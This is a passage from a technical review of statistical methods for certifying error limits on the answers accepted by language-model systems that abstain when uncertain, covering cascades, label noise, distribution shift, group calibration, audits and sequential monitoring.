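| Accepted answers | Errors, original score | Errors, score B | Errors, score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 200 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| 400 | 16 | 8 | 20 |
| 600 | 42 | 18 | 32 |
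| 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Acceptance rate after fixed-sequence testing | 20% | 60% | 0% |

Score B triples the original score's acceptance rate, although its AUROC is only 0.06 higher. At 600 accepted answers, it has a p-value of 0.011. Score C has a slightly higher AUROC than the original score and fewer errors among the first 600 answers, but no threshold on it can be certified, because 6% of its 100 most certain answers are wrong and the error rate never falls far enough below 5% as more answers are accepted. An operator should compare scores by their acceptance rates at the intended error limit rather than by AUROC.

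With real scores, too, the one that gets more answers accepted changes with the error limit. Badshah and colleagues compared the entropy of the judge's verdict with a score from a version of the judge they fine-tuned to predict its own errors. At a 10% limit on HotpotQA, the fine-tuned score raised the acceptance rate from 4% to 44%, but at a 5% limit on TriviaQA, it lowered the rate from 12% to zero.

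### Choosing a score without weakening the guarantee

If an operator tries several scores on the calibration set and keeps the one that accepts the most answers, an unsafe threshold has several chances to pass. This is the same multiple-testing problem that comes from trying several thresholds.

One remedy is to divide the failure probability among the scores. With three scores, each gets its own fixed sequence of tests at 5%/3 = 1.67%. The operator can still certify 600 answers with score B, because every p-value up to that point is below 1.67%. But if the operator had only the original score and score C to choose from, no answers could be certified after the correction. Each score would get 2.5%, and the original score would fail its first test, where the p-value is 0.037.

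The operator can instead choose the score on separate labels and then test it at the full 5%. Suppose 500 questions are used to choose the score and 500 to calibrate. The strictest threshold now accepts only 50 answers, too few to pass, so testing has to start at the second threshold. At the observed rates, score B would pass there with 4 errors among 200 accepted answers, then narrowly fail at the third with 9 among 300 (p = 0.065). The acceptance rate drops from 60% to 40%.

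For a handful of scores, the correction often loses less than a split. A split makes more sense with dozens of candidates, because the loss from splitting does not grow with their number. Labels from an earlier, similar project can also be used to choose a score, even if they are too different from the current questions to calibrate on.

Scores that need training raise the same issue. Badshah and colleagues trained theirs on the calibration set by cross-validation, scoring each fifth of the questions with a model trained on the other four fifths. A question's own label does not influence its score, but the scores still depend on the calibration labels as a group. The binomial argument assumes a score fixed in advance, so it does not directly cover these scores.

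### When no threshold passes

An empty result does not prove that the error limit can't be met. In the stability paper, Wang and colleagues likewise note that the lack of one of their certificates doesn't show that a threshold is unsafe. The remedy for an empty result depends on its cause.

More labels help if the observed error rate is already below the limit, as at t3, but they cannot help score C. An operator who adds labels after a failed test and tests again gets a second chance to pass, so the plan should allow for both tests from the start, for example with 2.5% for each.

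Loosening the limit is also legitimate, but doing so after seeing the results requires bounds that hold at all thresholds at once, which the Bonferroni correction provides. If each of the five thresholds in the running example has a Clopper-Pearson bound at the 1% level, the operator may pick any threshold afterwards and report its bound. No threshold passes under a 5% limit. A 6% limit would certify t2, with an acceptance rate of 20%, and a 7% limit would certify t3, with an acceptance rate of 40%. Since such small changes can make this much difference, it is worth checking whether there was a reason for the original limit beyond its being a round number.

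A poor uncertainty score can prevent a model from meeting an error limit that less accurate models meet. In *SafeGround*, Wang, Fan and Wang (2026) calibrated six models that locate where to click on a screen to follow a user's instruction. GTA1-7B clicked correctly 47% of the time, compared with 41% and 42% for two other models. Those two had a usable threshold at a 34% error limit, but GTA1-7B had none at 42% or below. Its uncertainty score was worse at separating correct clicks from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.63 against 0.80 or more for the other two.

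Using separate thresholds for different kinds of question can make up for a weak score. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) proves that this raises the acceptance rate when error rates differ between groups and the score carries no information within a group. For example, a system might answer 500 questions about appointments with 2% errors and 500 about drug doses with 20% errors, with a score unrelated to either the kind of question or whether the answer is correct. Any single threshold then gives an error rate of about 11%, so the system can't accept any answers at a 5% limit. With a threshold for each group, and enough labels to certify it, the system can answer every appointment question.

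### Cascades

In a cascade, a first system answers when its uncertainty is low enough and otherwise passes the question to a second, which may answer or abstain. The second system is usually larger, slower or has access to more information.

Calibrating each system separately on all questions does not guarantee that the cascade stays within the error limit, because the second system receives only the questions the first one declined, and those tend to be harder. Suppose the limit is 5%. The first system accepts 400 of 1,000 answers with 16 errors, and the second, tested alone, accepts 500 with 25 errors, so both observed rates are within the limit. But the first system has already answered 350 of those 500 questions, and they account for only 5 of the second system's errors. The remaining 150 contain the other 20. The cascade therefore gives 550 answers, 36 of them wrong, for an error rate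 of 6.5%.

There are two sound ways to keep a cascade within the error limit. One is to calibrate the second system on the questions the first declines. If both systems then meet the limit, so does the cascade, because its error rate is a weighted average of theirs. The other is to treat the cascade as a single gate with two thresholds and count errors among all the answers it gives.

#### Trust or Escalate

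*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a cascade of language models that predict which of two texts people would prefer. An error is a disagreement with the human majority. Mistral-7B judges first. If it isn't confident, GPT-3.5-turbo judges next, then GPT-4-turbo, and the system abstains if none of them is confident.

The cascade depends on a better confidence score than the probability a judge assigns to its verdict. On one benchmark, Mistral's probability ranked right and wrong verdicts worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.457. The replacement score is computed by prompting the judge five times, each time with example preferences from a different annotator, and averaging the resulting probabilities. This raised Mistral's AUROC to 0.632 and GPT-4-turbo's from 0.642 to 0.723.

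Jung and colleagues set the thresholds by fixed-sequence testing, starting from the strictest. With 500 labels, a 10% limit on disagreement and a 10% failure probability, the cascade judged 55.7% of pairs of summaries. Agreement on the test data reached 90% in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits, and GPT-4-turbo made fewer than half of the accepted judgements. GPT-4-turbo alone, with a threshold chosen from the observed error rate and no allowance for sampling error, judged slightly more pairs (57.7%) but reached 90% agreement in only 47.5% of splits. In a second test, on chatbot conversations with a 20% limit, the cascade judged 79.1% of pairs, and the two cheaper models judged 88.1% of those.

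Jung and colleagues claim that the guarantee covers the whole cascade. This holds if each judge's threshold passes its test on the pairs that reach that judge, and if the judges' failure probabilities add up to no more than delta. The starting threshold also has to accept at least 22 calibration pairs, because at these settings a threshold that accepts fewer can't pass the test even with no errors.

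#### Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain

Badshah and colleagues use the same judge for both stages, but add the top three web search results to its prompt in the second. The table gives the acceptance rates at a 20% error limit when Qwen3-8B judges its own answers.

| What the judge may use | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| First verdict only | 59% | 5% |
| Second prompt with the search results left blank | 83% | 57% |
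| Second prompt with search results | 100% | 74% |
| The same, with a Bonferroni correction | 93% | 30% |

The paper attributes the gain to the retrieved evidence and states that no version without retrieval accepted more than 7% on HotpotQA, but its results list 57% for the blank prompt. By these figures, most of the improvement on HotpotQA comes from changing the prompt, and the retrieved evidence adds 17 points. The evidence had a clearer effect on PopQA, where it raised the judge's accuracy from 44% to 88%. At 88% accuracy, the judge meets a 20% error limit without abstaining, so the acceptance rate rose from 3% to 100%.

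The proof covers the whole cascade, but only for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. The main experiments search every pair of observed scores and keep the one that accepts the most verdicts, without correcting for the search. With 1,000 calibration questions there can be a million pairs, so a Bonferroni correction allows each pair a failure probability of only 0.000005%. At a 10% error limit, a pair then needs at least 160 accepted verdicts to pass. The last row of the table shows the effect of this correction. Badshah and colleagues argue that the correction is very loose because neighbouring pairs accept nearly the same verdicts. They are probably right, but this does not guarantee that the uncorrected choice meets the error limit. A grid of ten thresholds per stage, fixed beforehand, would lower the minimum to 73. Fixed-sequence testing along a preset path of pairs would need no correction.

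#### LEC's two-model routing

LEC's routing rule also treats the cascade as a single system, applying the single-model test to the accepted answers of both models together. Of the threshold pairs that pass, it selects the one that accepts the most answers.

In the LEC paper, Wang and colleagues report that at a 5% error limit on CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-3B alone accepted 20.3% of questions. Adding LLaMA-3.1-8B as the second model in a cascade raised this to 33.9%, but LLaMA-3.1-8B alone accepted about 33.4%. With the stronger Qwen2.5-7B as the first model, the cascade raised the rate from 50.7% to 51.0%. The first pair also saves only a modest amount of computation, because the second model still has to run on the 83% of questions that the first one declines. The experiments do confirm that calibrating each model separately fails, since the cascade then exceeded its error limit.

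The theorem states a calibration-averaged guarantee for the whole cascade, but its proof contains the same faulty step as the single-model proof. The conclusion is also false. If the two models give the same answers and scores, a pair of thresholds accepts exactly the answers that pass the looser one. The routing rule then reduces to the single-model rule, so the counterexample with a 20.8% error rate under a 20% limit still applies. The paper's extension to longer cascades fails for the same reason.

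*BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calibrates cascades for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model consults documents before answering. In the stability paper, Wang and colleagues write that LEC's constraint provides a foundation for work on routing, and they cite *BalanceRAG* as an example. The constraint is sound, but any cascade whose guarantee relies on LEC's theorem needs a different proof.

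#### SafeGround

SafeGround's first model proposes ten click positions for each instruction, and the uncertainty score measures how widely they scatter over the screen. If the score passes the threshold, the system clicks. Otherwise, it hands the instruction to Gemini 3 Pro and always accepts that model's click. The error guarantee covers only the first model's accepted clicks.

With Holo1.5-7B as the first model and a 34% limit, the cascade was right 58.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for Holo1.5-7B alone and 53.3% for Gemini alone. About 41% of the cascade's clicks were still wrong, which is consistent with the guarantee because the limit covers only the clicks that the first model makes. A user who doesn't know which model made a click therefore can't rely on that limit. Even for the first model's clicks, the guarantee has a gap, because Wang and colleagues search for the loosest threshold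 that passes and don't correct for that search.

None of these four experiments applies a calibrated threshold to one of 2026's strongest models. Gemini 3 Pro, the most recent large model among them, answers without a threshold. Zong and colleagues used two small models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and mostly studied prompts that carry no guarantee. A more accurate model can meet the same error limit with a score that separates right from wrong answers less well, so acceptance rates on these benchmarks would probably be higher today. These results don't show how well the newest models' scores rank their remaining errors.

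### Certifying acceptance as well as error

A system can meet a limit on accepted errors by answering almost no questions. If it answers only the easiest question in a thousand, its error rate may be close to zero. Zong and colleagues found similar behavior without a threshold. Llama-3-8B answered 0.2% of the questions in PopQA when told that it could say "I don't know".

Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, bound the error rate from above and the acceptance rate from below at the same time. They add a lower bound on utility, defined as the average value of accepted answers minus a fixed cost for each abstention. The procedure divides the data into three parts:

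1. Train the model and its score on the first part.
2. Use the second part to fix a list of candidate settings, along with the error limit, the minimum acceptance rate and the failure probability.
3. On the third part, used only once, calculate all three bounds for every candidate.
4. Among the candidates that meet both the error limit and the minimum acceptance rate, choose the one with the highest guaranteed utility. If there are none, report that the target is infeasible.

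With probability at least 1 − delta, all the bounds hold simultaneously for the chosen setting. The error bound applies to the linear loss from LEC, averaged over all questions, and accounts for how much that loss varies. Accounting for this variation helps when the system abstains often, because declined questions have a loss of zero. If the minimum acceptance rate falls from 40% to 10%, the allowance for sampling error doubles in Yu and Liu's bound but quadruples in a Hoeffding-type bound.

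In experiments on images, the method certified acceptance rates up to 22 percentage points higher than a Hoeffding-based method did on one segmentation task, and had no advantage on another. For right-or-wrong answers, an operator can use the exact binomial test to build a simpler joint certificate. In the running example, suppose the fixed sequence uses 4 percentage points of the 5% failure probability. It still certifies t2, because the p-values up to that threshold, 0.037 and 0.026, are both below 0.04. The remaining percentage point is divided among the five thresholds to compute Clopper-Pearson lower bounds on their acceptance rates. At t2 this bound is a little over 16%. The operator can then state with 95% confidence that at most 5% of accepted answers are wrong and that the system answers at least 16% of questions. The operator can improve the second figure by scoring more unlabelled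 questions, because measuring the acceptance rate doesn't require labels.

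## Checking that the guarantee holds in use

In the running example, fixed-sequence testing certified the threshold t2, so the operator can have 95% confidence that at most 5% of the answers accepted at that threshold are wrong. The guarantee holds for questions like those in the calibration set, answered by the same system and marked by the same rule. It can fail if the calibration labels were wrong, the calibration examples were related to one another, the questions change, or someone updates the model.

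### Errors in the labels

A guarantee limits only the errors that the labelling rule detects. For example, the similarity cut-off of 0.7 that Wang and colleagues use for COIN may miss a wrong date, because two sentences that differ only in a date can be very similar.

Suppose the rule misses a share m of the wrong accepted answers and flags a share f of the right ones as wrong. If the true accepted-error rate is R, then

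measured rate = (1 − m) × R + f × (1 − R)

and solving for R gives

R = (measured rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

| Measured rate | Wrong answers missed, m | Right answers flagged, f | True rate, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 20% | 0% | 6.3% |
| 5% | 50% | 0% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 0% | 2% | 3.1% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 3.8% |

Both m and f refer to accepted answers. A grader that is accurate overall may miss more errors among these, because the wrong answers that pass the gate may also be the most plausible. In a small sample, one missed error can change the result. If the rule missed one error among the 200 answers at t2, the true count would be five, the p-value would rise from 0.026 to 0.062, and t2 would fail.

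Random labelling mistakes usually make the threshold stricter. Most accepted answers are right, so random flips mark more right answers as wrong than wrong answers as right. If 5% of labels flip, a true error rate of 5% is measured as 9.5%. *SCOPE* (2026) tests this on language models that judge which of two responses people prefer, flipping up to 20% of the calibration labels. With a 10% limit, the error rate on clean test labels stayed below the limit and fell as the noise increased, but at 20% noise many of the systems accepted almost nothing. Salem and colleagues saw the same pattern with Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge, where flipping 10% of labels cut the acceptance rate from 85% to 9%.

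These experiments don't cover a grader that consistently misses one kind of error. That problem shows up when people re-mark a sample of accepted answers and find errors that the rule passed.

### A different mix of questions

A threshold can also fail because hard questions become more common. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 calibration questions were easy and 200 were hard, and the ratio of hard to easy questions later increases sixfold.

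| Questions | Number asked | Accepted at t2 | Wrong | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, easy | 800 | 180 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Calibration, hard | 200 | 20 | 3 | 15.0% |
| Calibration, all | 1,000 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% |
| Later, easy | 800 | 180 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Later, hard | 1,200 | 120 | 18 | 15.0% |
| Later, all | 2,000 | 300 | 19 | 6.3% |

The system performs exactly as before on each kind of question, but the overall error rate rises from 2.0% to 6.3%, which exceeds the limit.

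Salem and colleagues produced this effect by calibrating one threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then testing it on a set in which half were hard. The test error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 11% and 9% when the mix of questions stayed the same. They had defined difficulty by the same score that the threshold uses, which could have created the effect artificially. When they defined it by another model's score instead, the figures were still 31% and 36%.

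Entirely new kinds of question can cause larger failures. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the possible intents behind a customer's message. They certified thresholds on six tasks for a 10% error limit, then ran 27 tests on changed data. With Qwen3-0.6B, a threshold on the highest option probability exceeded the limit in 15 tests, while a threshold on a score trained to predict errors exceeded it in five. On two of the new tasks, even the most confident 5% of decisions were wrong 30–60% of the time, so no useful threshold could have met the limit. When they removed the correct option from the list, so that every answer was wrong, their full method still answered about 60% of the questions.

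Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for changes that the calibration data do not represent. Wang and colleagues likewise limit the guarantees in their stability paper to exchangeable or i.i.d. data.

The operator can often see a change before labelling any answers. In the table, the acceptance rate falls from 20% to 15%. At 500 questions a day, about 75 answers are accepted instead of 100, while the daily count normally has a standard deviation of only 9. The operator can also compare the scores, topics or chosen options with those in the calibration set. In experiments by Saeed and colleagues, a chi-squared test on how often the model chose each option detected 95–99% of changes in how often each option was correct. Detectors based on confidence or on the text missed these changes.

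However, those changes had not lowered the models' accuracy, so an alarm is a reason to label new questions but doesn't prove that the error rate is too high. The error rate can also be too high without an alarm, because a model can stay confident on questions it gets wrong.

### Reweighting the calibration set

An operator who knows how the mix has changed can correct the estimate without new labels by giving each calibration question a weight equal to its new frequency divided by its old one. In the table, easy questions fell from 80% to 40% of the total, so each gets a weight of 0.5. Hard questions rose from 20% to 60%, so each gets a weight of 3. The weighted error rate at t2 is

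(0.5 × 1 + 3 × 3) / (0.5 × 180 + 3 × 20) = 9.5 / 150 = 6.3%

which matches the later rate in the table.

This depends on three assumptions:

- The chance of error on a given question has not changed. If a bank changes its fees, old answers about fees become wrong, and reweighting old labels can't reveal it.
- The calibration set includes every kind of question that users now ask. No weight can make up for a topic with no examples.
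- The weights are accurate. Operators usually have to estimate them from unlabelled questions, and mistakes in the weights carry over to the error rate.

Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate it. By a standard approximation, the 200 weighted answers here are about as informative as 100 equally weighted ones. The weighted error count is no longer binomial, so the Clopper-Pearson bound does not apply. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* gives a finite-sample bound for weighted losses, but the bound requires a known maximum weight, and its allowance for sampling error grows in proportion to that maximum.

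Calibrating on fresh labels avoids these assumptions. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B from MMLU-Pro, a set of harder multiple-choice questions, to ARC-Challenge, the old threshold accepted answers to 29% of the new questions, and reweighting raised this to 38%. Calibrating on new labels raised it to 56% with 100 labels and 70% with 500. With only 25, the system accepted nothing, because a 10% limit on the error rate requires at least 29 accepted answers with no errors.

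### Dependence, updates and repeated calibration

Answers to questions from one user, or fields read from one document, tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. The design effect is the factor by which this clustering multiplies the variance of the error rate. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives a rough effective sample size. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* reports design effects of 1.84 to 2.45 for fields that a language model extracted from documents. With a design effect of 2, the 4 errors among 200 answers at t2 would be equivalent to 2 among 100, which would raise the p-value to 0.12 and make t2 fail the test.

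Dependent errors cluster, so error rates vary more between documents, users or days than they would if errors were independent. An operator who sees this variation should treat the document or user as the unit of sampling.

Bourigault and colleagues say their guarantee covers the complete frozen pipeline, from generating candidate answers to searching for proofs. A new model version, prompt or document index therefore requires a new calibration. When Salem and colleagues changed Qwen3-4B's prompt to ask for explicit reasoning, the error rate at the old threshold rose from 7.3% to 20.3%, against a 10% limit. Recalibration brought it down to 6.7% but cut the acceptance rate from 67% to 36%. Rewriting the prompt in formal language had almost no effect, so it is hard to predict which edits matter. If a supplier may update a model without notice, the operator can regularly rerun a fixed set of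 questions and compare the scores. Because the questions stay the same, a change in scores suggests a change in the system rather than in its users.

Each recalibration is another chance to set an unsafe threshold. If an operator recalibrates every month with fresh labels and a 5% failure probability, the chance that at least one of the year's twelve thresholds is unsafe can be as high as 46%. To have 95% confidence in all twelve, the operator would need a failure probability of about 0.4% each time. With a 5% error limit, this raises the minimum number of accepted answers needed for each recalibration from 59 to 107, even if none of them is wrong.

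New labels for accepted answers can justify tightening the threshold, but loosening it also requires labels for declined questions. User complaints can't replace these labels because they are not a random sample of accepted answers or declined questions.

### Calibrating within groups

Accepted answers can have an error rate of 5% overall but 15% in one group, for example if that group supplies a quarter of them and the rest have an error rate of 1.7%.

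Giving each group its own threshold, which is called Mondrian calibration in conformal prediction, avoids this. The operator must be able to assign a new question to its group without knowing whether the answer is right.

In the example with easy and hard questions, the operator could divide the 5% failure probability equally between the two groups. The easy group then passes at t2, with one error among 180 accepted answers and a p-value of 0.001. The hard group can't pass, because it has only 20 accepted answers and would need at least 72 even if none were wrong. At its 10% acceptance rate, getting 72 would take about 720 labelled hard questions. If the true error rate at t2 were 15%, the operator would also need a stricter threshold, which would accept fewer answers and so require still more labels. Until the operator finds a threshold that passes, the system declines every hard question.

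Setting a separate threshold for each group of questions protects against changes in the mix of questions. In the test with extra hard questions, Salem and colleagues found that no trials exceeded the error limit for Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B when each difficulty level had its own threshold. Their full method also lets a question that fails its group's threshold try a broader group's. On ARC-Challenge with Qwen3-4B, the full method accepted 48% of questions, compared with 85% for a single threshold. About 11 percentage points of the difference came from the Bonferroni correction. Most of the rest came from calibrating each broader group only on the questions that its subgroups declined, which tend to be harder.

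The broader threshold also weakens the protection because it is calibrated on leftover questions from several groups together. One group's leftovers can therefore have an error rate above the limit, which can raise that group's overall error rate above the limit too.

### The document-extraction study

*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* tests group calibration on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from 800 receipts. Only 49% of the fields were correct, and the error limit was 10%. The study identifies two ways the calibration can fail besides clustering.

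Using the same fields to train the uncertainty score and set the threshold can push the error rate over the limit. With a flexible score, 41.6% of fields passed the threshold, but 12.7% of those were wrong, and the error rate was over the limit in 95% of the splits. Using separate documents for the two steps reduced the acceptance rate to 26.6% and the error rate to 9.2%.

The other is tied scores, because a threshold must accept all the fields with the same score or none of them. A software fault zeroed one of the score's inputs for every field, which left only 257 distinct scores, compared with 1,702 in an earlier, smaller data set. The smallest group a threshold could accept had 245 fields and an 11.4% error rate, so no threshold could pass. The author reproduced the failure by zeroing the same input in the earlier data set, which reduced the certified acceptance rate from 3.0% to 0.1%.

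With these faults corrected, the study compares several kinds of guarantee. The first row uses a more flexible score than the others. The three groups are based on how clearly the extracted value matches a location on the page, and the high-probability guarantees allow a 10% chance of failure for each group.

| Guarantee | Acceptance rate | Error rate among accepted fields | Splits over the 10% limit |
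|---|---|---|---|
| On average, one threshold | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| High-probability in each group, treating fields as independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| The same, corrected for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| High-probability in each group, treating documents as independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The method in the last row relies on the most realistic assumption, but it limits the average of the individual documents' error rates, not the overall error rate across fields. It certified nothing in almost half the splits, and counting those splits as having zero error lowers its error rate from 3.8% to 2.0%.

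The guarantee claimed in the first row fails in the same way for a system that is wrong 40% of the time regardless of the score. The rule behind it accepts a threshold if (errors + 1)/(accepted fields + 1) is at most 10%, which is slightly looser than LEC's rule.

Group thresholds did not always increase the number of fields accepted. On the receipts, they accepted 17.1% of fields under the high-probability guarantee, compared with 9.1% for a single threshold. On a set of forms with higher accuracy, they accepted 14.9%, compared with 28.0% for the single threshold. Group thresholds help most when one group prevents a shared threshold from passing. Otherwise, dividing the labels among groups loses more accepted fields than separate thresholds gain, so group thresholds are worth using only if the operator needs a guarantee for each group.

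### Why a single question has no such guarantee

*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* cites a result by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès that exact guarantees are possible for groups of inputs but not for each individual input. Shrinking the groups until each contains one question would therefore lose the exact guarantee.

Calibration data contain almost no information about rare questions. Suppose one kind of question makes up one in a million of those asked, and the model either always answers it correctly or always answers it wrongly. A calibration set of 1,000 questions has a 99.9% chance of containing no examples of it, so the calibration data would almost always be the same in both cases. A procedure that accepts this kind of question when the model is always right will therefore nearly always accept it when the model is always wrong. The same applies to every other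 rare kind of question. To guarantee a low error rate for each one without further assumptions, the system would have to decline nearly all of them.

So an operator can't use a 5% accepted-error rate to tell a user that their particular answer has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. Guarantees are still possible for groups with enough labelled examples. Estimates for individual questions are also possible under stronger assumptions, such as that similar questions have similar error rates, but they are only as good as those assumptions. If users repeat one question often and the model samples a new answer each time, that question can be its own group.

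### Auditing accepted answers

An audit estimates the error rate among the answers that users actually received:

1. Choose the period, the groups and the sample size in advance.
2. Draw a random sample from the accepted answers in that period.
3. Have people mark the answers without seeing the uncertainty scores or the automatic labels.
4. Calculate one-sided Clopper-Pearson bounds above and below the observed error rate.

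If the upper bound is at or below the limit, the audit supports the guarantee. If the lower bound is above the limit, the audit contradicts it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. For a 5% limit, 200 audited answers and 95% confidence in each direction, the three outcomes are:

| Errors among 200 answers | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | The error rate is below 5% |
| 5 to 15 | Inconclusive |
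| 16 or more | The error rate is above 5% |

Even a system with a true error rate of 2% has only a 63% chance of making four or fewer errors, so an inconclusive audit is not unusual. The operator should take a separate sample for each group that has its own guarantee.

The document-extraction study included an audit of this kind. Three people who could not see the automatic results checked 149 accepted fields and found two (1.3%) wrong. The 95% interval reached 4.8%, well below the 10% limit, but it may be too narrow because fields from the same receipt are related. The paper attributes the low rate to pessimistic automatic labels, since 21% of the fields flagged as errors were correct. Removing 21% of the flagged errors would lower the measured rate only from 9.7% to about 7.7%, so the share of false flags was probably higher among accepted fields.

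### Checking continuously

An operator who repeats a fixed-sample test after every new label has many chances of a false alarm. If the true error rate were exactly 5%, repeating a test at the 5% significance level would eventually produce one. A sequential test allows for repeated checks.

One such test keeps a running total that starts at 1 and compares the 5% limit with a worrying error rate, such as 10%. After each audited answer, the operator multiplies the total by

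- 0.10/0.05 = 2 if the answer is wrong
- 0.90/0.95 = 0.947 if the answer is right

If each answer has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, given the earlier results, the total does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, or 5%. The operator can check the total after every label and raise an alarm if it reaches 20. The alarm takes about 160 labels on average if the true error rate is 10%, and about 35 if it is 20%.

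A long period of good answers makes this test slow to detect a later problem. After 200 answers with four errors, the total is about 0.0004. If the error rate then rose to 10%, the test would need more than 500 further labels to raise an alarm. CUSUM, a standard method for detecting changes, avoids this by resetting the total to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With resets, false alarms eventually happen even if the system is safe, so the operator needs a higher alarm level. At an alarm level of 1,000, false alarms are at least 1,000 labels apart on average, and detecting a rise to 10% takes up to about 350 labels. Saeed and colleagues use CUSUM on signals that need no labels, and they set alarm levels so that at most 5% of simulated streams without a change trigger an alarm.

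### Testing a published guarantee

Papers often support a 95% high-probability guarantee by showing that the average test error rate over many random splits is below the limit. This isn't enough, because the error rate can still exceed the limit in too many splits. If the error rate is 3% in 80 splits and 8% in the other 20, the average is 4%, but the error rate exceeds a 5% limit in 20% of splits. In the first row of the document-extraction table, the average error rate is below the limit, but 47.5% of splits are above it.

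For COIN, Wang and colleagues plot the average test error rate over 100 trials with a band of one standard deviation on each side. If the error rates are roughly normally distributed, up to about 16% of trials could exceed the limit even when the whole band is below it. Lin and Dong also report only averages, but an average is closer to what their method is designed to control.

Counting the splits where the error rate exceeds the limit is a better check, but the count includes sampling noise from the test set. Salem and colleagues found that a single threshold for Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 11% of trials, although they had set the failure probability to 5%. They attribute this to a loose Clopper-Pearson bound on a small calibration set, but a looser bound should cause fewer violations. When the calibration and test sets are the same size, a threshold that only just passes can exceed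 the limit in about 12% of trials from test noise alone. Their search also picks the loosest passing threshold from 100 candidates without correcting for multiple testing.

With a large labelled data set, an evaluator can remove the test noise:

1. Treat the whole data set as the population.
2. Draw a calibration set from it at random, with replacement, and run the published procedure.
3. Calculate the error rate at the chosen threshold over the whole data set. This is the true R(T) for that population.
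4. Repeat many times and count how often R(T) exceeds the limit. Draws that yield no threshold count as safe, but report their number separately.

If the claimed failure probability is 5%, zero or one failure in 100 draws supports the claim at 95% confidence, and ten or more contradict it. Two to nine failures are inconclusive, but the evaluator can run thousands of draws without labelling more data.

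The test result applies only to the population tested. A faulty threshold search may do well on a population whose error rate rises steeply past the limit, so the evaluator should include populations in which the error rate stays just above the limit over a wide range of thresholds.
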